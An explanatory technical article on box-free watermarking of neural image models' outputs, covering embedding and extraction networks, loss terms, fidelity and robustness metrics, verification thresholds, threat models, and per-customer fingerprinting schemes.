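# Box-free watermarking of model outputs and the trade-off between fidelity and robustness

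## What is box-free watermarking, and what is it for?

Box-free watermarking hides an owner's mark in the images that a neural network produces, so that the owner can later recognise the network's work from the images alone. It grew out of digital watermarking, which hides signals in photographs, sound and video to protect copyright. Box-free watermarking usually protects the network itself, and the marked images serve as evidence. These networks either generate images, such as from a text prompt, or process them, for instance by removing rain from a photograph or the ribs from a chest X-ray.

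Such networks are worth stealing because their training data is expensive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* that data for image processing must be correct at every pixel, so it costs much more than the labels a classifier needs. Many owners therefore keep the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) on their own servers and sell access through an interface, or API. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) lists ways the weights can still be stolen, including malicious insiders, attacks on the server, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of a computation such as its timing. Anyone with an account can also copy the network's behavior without the weights by sending in many inputs, keeping the outputs, and training a surrogate model on the pairs.

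The images a model produces circulate with no record of their source. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes watermarking as "attribution and accountability", separate from methods that restrict access or block copying. A watermark gives the owner evidence to show after a theft but does not prevent one.

### Three places for a mark

Researchers sort watermarks for neural networks into three families, according to where the mark sits and what a verifier needs to read it. Here, M is the host model (the network the owner wants to protect), M′ is its marked version, m is the mark, and D is the procedure that reads it.

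A white-box watermark sits in the weights. The owner trains the model on its normal task plus a second objective:

total loss = task loss + λ · mark loss, then m̂ = D(weights of M′)

Here m̂ is the extracted mark and λ sets how strongly training favors recovering it. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) describes an early method by Uchida and colleagues in which the owner flattens one layer's weights into a list, multiplies it by a secret random matrix, and reads positive results as 1s and negative results as 0s. The verifier needs the suspect model's weights, which a thief has no reason to hand over.

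A black-box watermark sits in the model's behaviour. The owner picks secret trigger inputs t, assigns them odd responses r, and trains the model to give them:

M′(t) = r for every trigger, then compare the suspect's answers with r

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) introduced trigger-based watermarking for classifiers in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, with sellers of pre-trained models in mind. The verifier only needs to query the suspect model, but doing so reveals the triggers.

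A box-free watermark sits in ordinary outputs. Two routes lead there. An embedding network E can add the mark after the host model has finished, or the owner can train the host model until its own outputs carry it:

y = E(M(x), m) or y = M′(x), then m̂ = D(y)

D is now an extraction network, and it works on any output y. The verifier does not choose the input x, or even know it. (The vocabulary invites one confusion: a box-free watermark often protects a model behind a "black-box API", which means only that users cannot see inside.)

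An, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks*, attribute the name "box-free" to how little watermark extraction depends on the model. They consider the approach applicable to language models too, but the term is used mainly for image models, because an image has room for a mark. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds almost 200,000 numbers, most of which can change slightly without anyone noticing, whereas a classifier may return only a single label, such as "cat", which has no room for a hidden logo. *ChainMarks* (2025) limits the category to networks with high-dimensional outputs for the same reason.

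Box-free watermarking is close to ordinary image watermarking. When the embedding network is entirely separate from the host model, the technique is image watermarking by neural network, as An, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *NWaaS*, a proposal for watermarking as a service. It still differs in purpose, because the owner hopes to detect copied models as well as copied images. It also differs technically when the model is self-watermarked, because the model's parameters then carry the mark and pass it to every new image.

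### Fidelity, robustness and payload

Li and colleagues adopt three conflicting requirements from media watermarking. Fidelity means that the marked system behaves like the unmarked one. Robustness means that the mark stays readable after someone alters the image or the model, or copies the model. Payload is the amount of information in the mark.

Payload, robustness and fidelity conflict because they share the host's limited capacity. The usual way to make a mark robust is to spread each bit over many pixels or weights, or to add error-correcting bits, and both leave less room for payload. Making the mark stronger instead disturbs the host more. In Uchida's weight watermark, increasing the payload caused read errors well before it noticeably hurt fidelity. A layer with 576 weights available for embedding held 1,024 bits without error, but at 2,048 bits, 28% of them were wrong. The classifier's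 test error rose only slightly, from 8.04% without a mark to 8.36%.

For box-free marks, payload needs some care. A logo image looks like a far larger payload than 100 bits. But in their default set-up Zhang and colleagues train the two networks for one particular logo, so a successful reading tells the verifier only that the mark is present. A 100-bit string that can differ from owner to owner carries more usable information than a picture that is always the same. (Zhang and colleagues also built a version that can choose among several logos.)

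### The scores

Fidelity scores compare a clean image with its marked version. Take a strip of four grey pixels with values 100, 120, 140 and 160, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and suppose the embedding network returns 101, 119, 141 and 159. Each pixel is off by one level, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 1. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts this on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) = 10 · log₁₀(65,025) ≈ 48.1 dB

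An error of two levels per pixel instead of one lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by 6 dB. Zhang and colleagues report a PSNR of 40 to 47 dB for their marked images, which corresponds to a typical error of 1 to 2.5 levels per pixel.

PSNR ignores where the error falls. Structural similarity, SSIM, compares the mean μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σ₁₂ of small patches, and averages the result over the image:

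SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical patches score 1. With the standard constants, the strip above scores 0.999. A flat strip of four 130s that becomes 131, 129, 131 and 129 has the same PSNR, 48.1 dB, but an SSIM of 0.983, because the change adds texture where there was none.

Neither score works for a generator that marks its own outputs, because there is no unmarked version of each picture to compare against. Researchers instead use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features across a large set of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more similar.

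The other scores compare the extracted mark with the true one. For a logo, the score is usually normalized cross-correlation (NCC), which Zhang and colleagues define as the inner product of the two images divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. If the true logo is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the extraction network returns (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2), the inner product is 1.7, the lengths are 1.41 and 1.22, and NCC is 0.98. For a string of bits, the score is bit accuracy, the share of positions that match. Rounding the same output to (1, 0, 1, 0) gives a bit accuracy of 1, and one wrong bit would lower it to 0.75. Some papers instead report the bit error rate, which is 1 minus bit accuracy.

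Random guessing gives a bit accuracy of about 0.5, so 0.6 is a much weaker result than it looks. Zhang's version of NCC can also overstate a match, because it does not subtract the mean, so two bright images correlate whatever they show. With white as 1 and black as 0, a blank white image scores 0.71 against a logo that is half white, and would pass a threshold of 0.95 against a logo that is more than about 90% white.

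### From a score to a verdict

A verifier has to turn the score into a yes or a no, and does so with a threshold. Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, work out what a threshold means for a mark of n bits. (GANs, generative adversarial networks, are an older family of image generators.) If the image has nothing to do with the owner, each extracted bit matches the owner's with probability one half. The chance that at least T bits match is then

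P(false alarm) = sum of C(n, k) / 2ⁿ for k = T, …, n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. For 100 bits, 62 or more matches occur by luck about once in a hundred images. (The paper prints a threshold of 60 for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its own formula gives 2.8% there.) The opposite error is to miss a real mark. To keep both errors at one in ten thousand, Fei and colleagues calculate, marked images need an average bit accuracy of at least 0.83.

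The coin-flip model is an idealisation. An extraction network may favour certain bits on clean photographs, so a particular owner's string may match more or less often than the formula predicts. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead set the threshold empirically, using a validation set of marked and unmarked images. They report both the true positive rate (marked images accepted) and the false positive rate (other images accepted).

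Published thresholds vary widely in strictness. *NWaaS*, by An and colleagues, collects several. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, by Yao, Song and Jin, adds a strict one for white-box watermarking, chosen to rule out forgery. The chances for 100 and 200 bits in the table come from the formula above.

| Threshold | Mark | Chance that random bits pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bit accuracy above 0.61 | 100 bits, in images | about 1 in 100 |
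| Bit accuracy above 0.69 | 200 bits, in images | about 2 in 100 million |
| Bit accuracy of at least 0.8829 | 256 bits, in weights | below 1 in 2¹²⁸ |
| NCC above 0.95 | logo image | no comparable figure |

Together, the move from 0.61 to 0.69 and the longer mark make a chance match more than a hundred thousand times rarer. The NCC row does not fit on this scale, because nobody has a coin-flip model for what an extraction network produces from a clean image. Authors instead pick a threshold of 0.95, or 0.96 in the removal study by An and colleagues, and then check that clean images fail. Papers often also report a success rate, the share of test images that clear the threshold, but two success rates of 100% may rest on very different standards of proof.

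*NWaaS* applies the 0.95 rule to the owner's deployed model but uses a looser rule for suspected copies, where the correct secret key need only score at least 0.5 higher in NCC than a random key. Copying degrades the output, so the 0.95 rule would miss real copies.

### Who attacks, and what the owner wants to prove

Robustness is only meaningful relative to an attacker, and Fei, Xia and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The first has the model's weights, through a leak or a broken licence, and can fine-tune the model (train it further), prune it (set small weights to zero) or store its weights at lower precision. The second can only query the API, and trains a surrogate model on the outputs. Either may also compress, blur or crop the images before anyone sees them. In both cases, the owner cannot inspect the suspect model and has to work from its images, which is the situation box-free watermarking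 is meant for.

Papers disagree on whether the attacker can use the extraction network. *NWaaS* assumes the attacker cannot. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) assumes a public verification service and also gives the attacker the network's gradients, which show how to change an image to weaken the mark. A mark that survives an attacker without this access may well fail against one who has it.

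Owners that license copies of a model to many customers can put a different mark, called a fingerprint, into each copy to find out who leaked it. Another threat is that two customers could average the weights of their copies to blur both fingerprints.

The same mark can be used to prove who owns a model and to trace where an image came from, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other. If a separate embedding network adds the mark and a thief takes only the host model, the owner can still trace every image that the official service produced, but the thief's images carry no mark and cannot be used to prove that the weights were stolen. If heavy compression destroys the mark in one picture, that picture can no longer be traced, but the owner can still prove ownership using other images from the same suspect. When a surrogate model has learned to reproduce the mark, its images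 support the claim of copying, but the owner's model never made them, so a naive tracing service would attribute them to the wrong source.

The goals also require different thresholds. A verifier testing one suspect model can pool evidence from many images, so a modest score on each may be enough. Someone tracing an image has to decide from that image alone, often while searching through many others. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that scans a million unrelated pictures will flag about ten thousand of them, and one that compares a picture with a thousand customers' fingerprints is almost certain to find a false match.

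## How is a watermark put into a model's output images and read back?

*Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual design for box-free watermarking, in which a separate network embeds the watermark and another extracts it. Other researchers had already trained pairs of networks to hide messages in photographs, and the paper's new step was to use such a pair to protect an image-processing model. The same group extended the design in 2021.

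### From a visible stamp to a hidden mark

Zhang and colleagues start with a crude scheme that stamps the same visible logo on every output. If a thief trains a surrogate model on these outputs, the surrogate draws the logo too, because leaving it out would raise the training error. But a visible logo spoils the images for paying customers, and the thief can paint over it in an image editor. The mark therefore has to be invisible but still the same in every image.

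Classical image watermarking can do this without neural networks. It uses two faint patterns, C₀ and C₁, and adds one of them to each block of the image:

marked block = block + α · C₀ to write a 0, or block + α · C₁ to write a 1

α sets the strength of the mark, and a reader recovers each bit by checking which pattern the block contains. Because each bit fills a whole block, an image can hold only tens of bits. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 64 bits and found that only one of four types of surrogate model reproduced the mark in its outputs. They then replaced the fixed patterns with trained networks, which can hide a whole logo.

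### The networks

Let b = M(x) be the host model's output before the mark m goes in. The owner trains M, freezes it, and then trains three other networks together.

The embedding network E turns b and m into the marked image y. It receives the two images stacked as colour channels, so a colour photograph and a colour logo of the same size give it six numbers per pixel, and it returns three. Zhang and colleagues use a U-Net, which shrinks an image in steps and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. This design suits a task where the output should be almost identical to the input.

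The extraction network D turns y into m̂, its estimate of the mark. Its output looks nothing like its input, and CEILNet, a network originally designed to remove reflections from photographs, worked much better for this task than a U-Net. CEILNet shrinks the image with three convolutional layers and rebuilds a picture with three more. Zhang and colleagues added nine blocks of layers between these two stages to give the network more learning capacity.

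The last network is a discriminator, Q, which takes an image and estimates the probability that it is unmarked. Q helps train E and is not used afterward.

### What the training penalises

Training minimises a single number, the sum of an embedding loss and an extraction loss:

L = L_emb + λ · L_ext

The embedding loss measures how visible the mark is. It has three terms, written here as averages over the training images:

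L_emb = λ₁ · pixel + λ₂ · feature + λ₃ · adversarial

pixel = average of (y − b)²

feature = average of (VGG(y) − VGG(b))²

adversarial = average of log Q(b) + average of log(1 − Q(y))

The pixel term keeps every pixel close to its original value. It squares the differences, so one pixel that is off by 10 levels adds as much to the loss as a hundred pixels that are off by 1. Training therefore tends to spread a faint mark over the whole image.

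For the feature term, Zhang and colleagues compare the two images' values in an early layer of VGG, a network trained to recognise objects. VGG's early layers respond to edges and textures, so the feature term can detect a faint but regular pattern that alters the texture, even though the pattern may barely change the pixel term.

The adversarial term targets traces that show up only across many images. Training adjusts the discriminator Q to increase this term and the embedding network E to decrease it. Suppose Q gives clean images a 0.9 chance of being unmarked and marked images a 0.1 chance. The term is then log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1), or about −0.21. If E improves until Q does no better than chance, both probabilities become 0.5 and the term falls to about −1.39.

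The extraction loss measures how well D reads, and also has three terms. Here m₀ is a blank image, and y and y′ are any two marked images:

L_ext = λ₄ · reconstruction + λ₅ · clean + λ₆ · consistency

reconstruction = average of (D(y) − m)²

clean = average of (D(x) − m₀)² + average of (D(b) − m₀)²

consistency = average of (D(y) − D(y′))²

The reconstruction term trains D to return the mark from marked images. The clean term trains it to return a blank from unmarked images, which include both the host model's inputs and its unmarked outputs. The consistency term trains it to return the same picture from every marked image. Zhang and colleagues set all the weights to 1 except λ₃, which is 0.01. In a second training stage, they add images from a practice surrogate model so that D also learns to read the mark in the outputs of copied models.

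At first sight the consistency term looks redundant, because if D returned m perfectly every time, all its outputs would already agree. Its effect appears when the reading is imperfect. Let D̄ be the average of all the extracted marks. The reconstruction term then splits into two parts:

average of (D(y) − m)² = (D̄ − m)² + average of (D(y) − D̄)²

The D̄ − m part is the error that all the images share, and the rest is the spread between images. Averaged over all pairs, the consistency term equals twice the spread, so adding it with equal weight makes training penalise spread three times as heavily as a shared error.

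### What happens without the clean and consistency terms

Zhang and colleagues tested two of these terms by training without them. Without the clean term, the extraction network found a mark in unmarked images. The problem was worst for the host model's own clean outputs. The picture extracted from them had a high NC with the true mark, so a verifier could not use an extracted picture as evidence. This happens because, if every training image contains the same logo, D can reach a perfect score by ignoring the image and always returning the logo.

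Without the consistency term, D recovered only a very weak mark or none, including from the output of a surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why, but a surrogate can only learn what its training images have in common. The extraction loss also trains the embedding network E, so penalising variation between the extracted marks probably makes E embed the mark more uniformly, which a surrogate can learn more easily.

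Zhang and colleagues illustrate both results with example images but give no success rates, so the size of each effect is unclear. The original clean term also covers only the host model's inputs and outputs, while a verifier may test images from anywhere. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version that trains D to return a blank for arbitrary unmarked images.

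### What λ means

λ works as an exchange rate between image quality and readability. A change to the marked image lowers the total loss only if each unit it adds to the embedding loss takes more than 1/λ units off the extraction loss. With λ = 1, a change that adds 0.001 to the embedding loss has to reduce the extraction loss by more than 0.001. With λ = 10, a reduction of just over 0.0001 is enough, so E will accept more visible damage for the same gain in readability.

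Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking* that if λ is too large, D reads the mark more often but the images look worse, and if λ is too small, the images look fine but the mark is too weak to extract.

This trade-off applies only to the embedding network. The embedding loss does not depend on the weights of the extraction network D, so λ only scales the loss that D is trained on. D's balance between finding marks and ignoring clean images depends on λ₄, λ₅ and λ₆.

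The best value can also change during training. In their 2021 redesign, Zhang and colleagues begin with λ = 1 and no adversarial term. When they add that term near the end, they raise λ to 10, presumably because the pressure to hide the mark would otherwise weaken the mark. Values of λ from different papers are not comparable because the losses they multiply use different distance measures and scales.

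### One photograph, from rain to verdict

For the deraining task, Zhang and colleagues took 12,100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public image collection, and added synthetic rain. They used 6,000 to train the watermarking networks, 6,000 to train surrogate models, and the remaining 100 for testing. The watermark was a colourful picture of a flower.

One of the test photographs goes through the system as follows:

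1. The customer uploads the rainy photograph x, and the host model returns a dry version, b. This version stays on the owner's server.
2. The embedding network receives b together with the flower and returns y. To the eye, y and b look the same (the average PSNR is about 40 dB).
3. The customer downloads y, which may later turn up on a website or in someone's training data.
4. The owner gives y to the extraction network, which returns a picture of the flower.
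5. The owner computes the NC between this picture and the original flower. The average in the tests was 0.9966, and all the test images passed the 0.95 threshold.
6. As a control, the owner can run D on x or b, which should produce a blank.

The experiment simplifies the first step by using the original rain-free photographs as the host model's outputs, so E and D learn from perfect deraining. A real host model would leave some streaks and blur, so the owner would do better to train E and D on its actual outputs.

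The embedding network E effectively learns a code for the mark that adapts to each photograph, rather than adding a faint flower, and the extraction network D learns to decode it. An and colleagues subtracted b from y in two box-free systems and amplified the difference fifty times. The result showed traces of the photograph's texture but little recognisable content, yet D could recover the full mark from this difference alone.

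### Training the host model itself

Because a thief who steals the host model can leave a separate embedding network behind, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Watermarking Neural Networks with Watermarked Images*, do without one. They train the host model and the extraction network together until the host's own outputs carry the mark:

L = task loss + θ · mark loss

θ looks like λ but trades away something different. In Zhang's design, every marked image has an unmarked twin, and λ controls how far apart they may drift. A self-watermarked model has no such twin, so Wu and colleagues compare its outputs with the correct answers for the task, and θ controls how much task performance they give up. They set it to 1 and treat both goals as equally important. (Zhang and colleagues also tried to merge the two jobs, by training one network to remove ribs from chest X-rays and mark the result. It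 came within 1.3 dB of an unmarked model.)

The mark loss contains counterparts of the reconstruction and clean terms, plus a new term for a secret key. The extraction network takes an image and a key, processes them separately, and then combines the results. Training pushes it to return the mark only when the image comes from the host model and the key is correct, and to return a blank when the key is wrong. Someone who steals the extraction network still cannot read the mark without the key.

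The key is a grid of random bits the same size as the mark. Neural networks learn coarse patterns more easily than fine ones, so Wu and colleagues give all the bits in each 4-by-4 block the same value. For a mark of 128 by 128 pixels, this would reduce the key from 16,384 independent bits to 1,024. Larger blocks would make training even easier and leave fewer independent bits.

*Decoder Gradient Shield* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a third arrangement, in which the owner trains the extraction network, freezes it, and then fine-tunes the host model until the frozen network extracts the right mark from the model's outputs. This arrangement is common for image generators.

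### How later systems changed the design

The 2021 redesign changed the mark itself. A fixed logo has to sit in the same place in every image, and a thief can break this pattern by randomly cropping and rotating the images before training a surrogate on them. The surrogate then can't predict where the logo should go and treats it as noise.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by attaching the mark to the picture's content. They find the edges in the image (or, for portraits, the eyes), fill them with one secret colour, and hide the resulting line drawing. Cropping or rotating the picture then moves its edges and the mark together. A plain sheet of the secret colour would also survive cropping, but D could then learn to return that colour for every image, the same failure the clean term is meant to prevent.

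The secret colour carries the payload. Each of its channels takes values 20 levels apart, which gives about 2,000 possible colours, or 11 bits. To read the mark, the verifier averages the extracted colour along the edges and accepts the mark if every channel of the average is within 10 levels of the right value. Edges cover only a small part of an image, so the loss gives them extra weight. If they cover a tenth of the pixels, for example, each edge pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel.

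This version also places an augmentation layer between E and D during training to flip, rotate, crop or resize the marked images before they reach D. Training with all of these changes from the start shifted the colours of the marked images. Zhang and colleagues got better results by adding one kind of change at a time and waiting for training to stabilise before adding the next.

*Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the separate embedding network, because the host model trains faster when it doesn't also have to learn to embed the watermark, but changes the network's internal structure. Each time a U-Net shrinks or enlarges an image, it can leave a faint grid that is invisible to the eye but shows up in the image's frequency spectrum, where an attacker could notice it. To suppress this grid, the embedding network blurs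 the image slightly before each shrinking step, using a filter that training cannot alter.

They also train D to return random noise for unmarked images, whereas the 2020 design uses a blank. The noise prevents the false matches that a white blank can produce under NC, because uniform random noise scores at most about 0.87 against any black-and-white logo.

More recent work has changed the terminology and the way the networks are deployed more than the method. In *Removing Box-Free Watermarks*, An and colleagues call the host model and the embedding network together an operation network. Both sit behind one interface, so the customer sends x and receives y but never sees b. An authorised party runs the extraction network separately. Their training loss keeps the pixel, adversarial, reconstruction and clean terms and makes the feature and consistency terms optional. *Decoder Gradient Shield*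 also drops the adversarial term. Both versions keep the three essential terms: pixel, reconstruction and clean. These train the networks to keep the image the same, return the mark when it is present, and return a blank when it is not.

The largest known deployment also adds the mark after generation. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for labelling AI-generated pictures, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The system is meant mainly to show where a picture came from rather than to protect the model. Google chose a separate encoder because it works with any image generator, so teams can replace their models without rebuilding the watermark. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add SynthID marks to its images, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026).

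Speed matters at this scale, though research papers rarely consider it. Gowal and colleagues want the encoder to add less than 10% to the time needed to generate an image. They expect the decoder to become the bottleneck, because search engines and social networks may want to check most of the images they handle, whether or not an AI made them.

### A different mark for every user

A separate embedding network can fairly easily give each customer a different mark if it has trained on many marks. The 2021 redesign uses a random secret colour for each training image, so one pair of networks can handle all 2,000 or so colours, and the owner could assign one to each customer. SynthID also varies its payload for different models and users.

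Watermarking is harder when customers receive the model itself, for instance inside a phone app. They could remove a separate embedding network, so the mark has to be in the model's weights, and each customer needs a different version. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, point out that existing methods often require retraining for every customer. One such method is Stable Signature, which writes a string of bits into the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels.

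Hot-Swap MarkBoard avoids this by building each customer's signature from interchangeable parts. The owner attaches one small module to the host model for each bit of the signature. The modules use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores a change to a large matrix of weights as the product of two much smaller matrices. The owner trains two versions of every module, a clean one, Bᵢ, and a marked one, B̃ᵢ. The marked version makes the model respond in a particular way to a secret trigger, such as a patch of noise in the input image. The weights for one customer are then

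W = W₀ + sum over i of ωᵢ · [(1 − sᵢ) · BᵢA + sᵢ · B̃ᵢA]

where W₀ is the original weights, A is a matrix that all the modules share, and sᵢ is the i-th bit of the customer's signature. A customer with the signature 101 gets the marked version of modules 1 and 3 and the clean version of module 2.

A small routing network sets the factor ωᵢ, which determines how much module i contributes for a given input. The network should switch on module i alone when the input contains trigger i, and it blends all the modules for ordinary inputs. This separation makes the bits independent. When Zhang and colleagues left out the training step that enforces the separation, swapping out any one module made every bit unreadable.

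Another part of the training keeps the clean and marked versions of each module nearly identical on ordinary inputs, so that any mixture of them still works. Without this part, the image generator's PSNR fell from 38 to 10 dB. To stop customers from deleting the modules, the owner also adds random numbers to the original weights and subtracts the same numbers from the modules. These changes cancel out when the modules are present, but a model without its modules produces badly distorted images.

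Training the modules for an image generator took a little over two hours, after which making a new customer's version took about 4 milliseconds. In tests with 1,000 customers and 10-bit signatures, Zhang and colleagues identified every customer correctly. But ten bits allow only 1,022 usable signatures, so with 1,000 in use, a single misread bit would almost certainly have pointed to an innocent customer. Zhang and colleagues also tested signatures of up to 28 bits, which allow about 268 million versions. An owner with far fewer customers could choose signatures that differ in several bits, so that a single misread bit would not point to another customer.

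Hot-Swap MarkBoard is a black-box method, even when the host model produces images. To read a signature, the verifier must send trigger images to the suspect model and decode the bits from its outputs. This can show which customer leaked a model if the model is still online to query, but the method cannot trace an image without access to the model that made it.

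## Why can marking outputs leave a model's function largely intact?

How much marking affects the host model depends on which network adds the mark. If a separate embedding network adds it, the host model's weights do not change, and the only loss is a small change to each image, which the owner can measure. If the owner trains the host model to mark its own outputs, its weights change. The model may perform almost as well on the test images, but its behaviour can shift on untested inputs.

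### A separate embedding network

As before, let b = M(x) be the host model's output and y = E(b, m) the marked version. Marking does not affect the host model, so for every input x, including those in no test set, the model returns the same b as it would without the watermark. If it misses a rain streak in a photograph, it would have missed that streak anyway. Any damage the watermark does is in the difference y − b.

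An embedding network can also mark images that don't come from a neural network. Zhang and colleagues attached one to a hand-designed texture-smoothing algorithm, and the marked images had a PSNR of 44.2 dB against the unmarked ones. They also marked photographs from high-end cameras directly, with a PSNR of 46.6 dB.

The size of the loss depends on the images. The same design scored 44 to 47 dB on chest X-rays but only 40 to 42.5 dB on derained photographs. Like any neural network, the embedding network could also handle an unusual picture badly. But the owner has both b and y and can compare them before sending anything out. The owner could also cap the change at 5 levels per pixel, which would keep the PSNR from falling below about 34 dB on any input, though the cap might weaken the mark in some images.

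The extra step also takes time. Zhang and colleagues needed about 5 milliseconds to mark a 256-by-256-pixel image on a graphics processor.

### A host model that marks its own outputs

Zhang and colleagues tested the self-watermarked arrangement by comparing two versions of a deraining network, one trained only to remove rain and the other trained to also hide the flower logo in its outputs. Measured against the true rain-free photographs, the original model scored 32.49 dB and the self-watermarked one 32.13 dB. Both had an SSIM of 0.93, and the extraction network found the logo in every test image.

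The 0.36 dB drop raises the typical error from about 6.05 to 6.31 levels per pixel. It is unclear how much of this increase comes from the mark, because Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each model, and training the same network twice from different starting points would probably also change the score a little.

With a separate embedding network, the same logo on the same task scored 41.21 dB, but this isn't directly comparable with the self-watermarked model's 32.13 dB. The first figure measures how close marked images are to unmarked ones, while the second measures how close the model's outputs are to the correct answers, so it includes the model's mistakes in removing rain. The separate network's score against the correct answers can be roughly estimated. The original deraining model has a mean squared error of about 36.7, and the separate mark adds about 4.9 if it is unrelated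 to the deraining mistakes. The total of 41.6 corresponds to 31.9 dB, slightly worse than the self-watermarked model. So I would not expect the separate network to do better on average task performance, but it has the advantage that the owner knows what has changed.

With the self-watermarked model, the owner knows much less, because two equally accurate models can behave differently. Outputs that are 6.05 and 6.31 levels away from the correct answer could be nearly identical, or as much as 12.4 levels apart if the models err in opposite directions.

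Formal definitions can leave the same gap. *RIGA* (2019), a paper on white-box watermarking, requires a marked classifier to satisfy

Pr[F(x; w_marked) = y] ≈ Pr[F(x; w) = y]

where F is the classifier, w and w_marked are its weights without and with the mark, and the inputs x and correct labels y come from the data distribution. A model can meet this requirement while getting different examples wrong. The requirement also places no limit on what happens to inputs from outside the distribution, such as an X-ray from a type of scanner that was missing from the data.

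### Comparing the old model with the new one

An owner who fine-tunes an existing model can keep the old version, give both the same input and compare their outputs. This is especially useful when a task has no single correct answer. In *CycleGANWM*, for example, Lin, Tondi and colleagues (2022) trained a mark into CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of image into another without matched pairs of examples.

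Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, made this kind of comparison for the decoder, the part of an image generator that turns a compressed representation into pixels. They had fine-tuned the decoders of three generators to make a mark easier to recover. They then decoded the same 1,000 representations with the old and new versions. The average PSNR between the two was 37.6 dB for one generator, 39.5 dB for another and 29.0 dB for the third. They conclude that the final images do not deviate significantly from the originals. That seems generous for the third generator, where 29.0 dB means a typical difference of 9 levels per pixel. (The figures include a separate layer that helps align the image before reading, so fine-tuning alone changed less.)

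*AngelFingerprint* (2026) describes a similar check on Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. The mark is in a LoRA module, so switching the module off gives the original model's output for comparison. The marked images are close to the originals but have a faint, grid-like texture visible on close inspection.

FID compares whole collections of images, so it can miss such changes. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarks that are built into image generators, using 5,000 images for each. Stable Signature, which fine-tunes the generator, improved FID by 0.20. But its score on CLIP-IQA, a neural network's rating of how good an image looks, fell by 4.2% of the range of scores for unmarked images. The other five methods leave the weights alone and change the random noise from which the generator starts, and their CLIP-IQA scores moved by less than 1%. Abud and colleagues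 suggest that fine-tuning may cause subtle shifts that FID does not capture, although they consider the quality loss negligible for all six methods. Because they tested only one fine-tuned method, the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

A watermark can change a model's function even if it leaves the weights alone. For a given key and message, Gaussian Shading, one of the five noise-based methods, halves the range of possible starting noise. According to *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026), this makes the pictures less varied, with no observed effect on FID. The same paper argues that a watermark's designer should promise to preserve the original model's properties and leave image quality to the model's provider. METR, another noise-based method in *WARP*, improved FID by 1.82, but by that standard even an improvement can count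 against a watermark because it means the generator's output changed. A separate embedding network avoids this problem because it acts only after the generator has finished.

### When the host model struggles to learn the mark

Owners who publish their models have a good reason to accept changed weights. As Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, users of an open model can bypass a separate embedding network by deleting one line of code. The researchers trained several marks into a diffusion model that turns random noise, step by step, into a compressed representation called a latent. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels. Each mark changes either the pixels or the latent.

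| Arrangement | FID (lower is better) | Average bit accuracy after image alterations |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 10.66 | – |
| Pixel mark, separate network | 10.84 | 97.8% |
| Pixel mark, trained into the decoder with a low weight on reading | 11.37 | 89.2% |
| Pixel mark, trained into the decoder with a high weight on reading | 17.08 | 93.0% |
| Latent mark, separate network | 11.42 | 95.2% |
| Latent mark, trained into the decoder | 11.48 | 96.8% |
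| Latent mark, trained into the diffusion model | 10.90 | 94.8% |

The pixel mark did little harm to the images when a separate network added it, but the decoder could not learn to add it with as little harm. When Rebuffi and colleagues only trained the decoder to copy the marked images, FID stayed at 10.72, but bit accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. Placing a high weight on reading the mark during training raised accuracy to 93% but did far more damage to the images. They tentatively suggest that the decoder lacks the capacity to reproduce the pixel mark's very fine detail. The latent mark, which has a coarser structure, transferred easily.

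This may also help explain why Zhang's deraining network lost so little. The network already has to output a detailed photograph, and a faint pattern adds little to that. The same may not hold for every host model and every mark.

### Marks in the weights can be cheap too

In early work on white-box watermarking, marking a model's weights also did little harm to its function, so these results do not support the idea that marking the outputs protects it better. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and wrote a 256-bit mark into one layer. The unmarked network got 8.04% of the test images wrong. With the mark, the error was 7.97%, 8.21% or 8.37%, depending on how they spread the bits over the weights. The lowest of these is 7 fewer mistakes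 in 10,000 images, well within chance.

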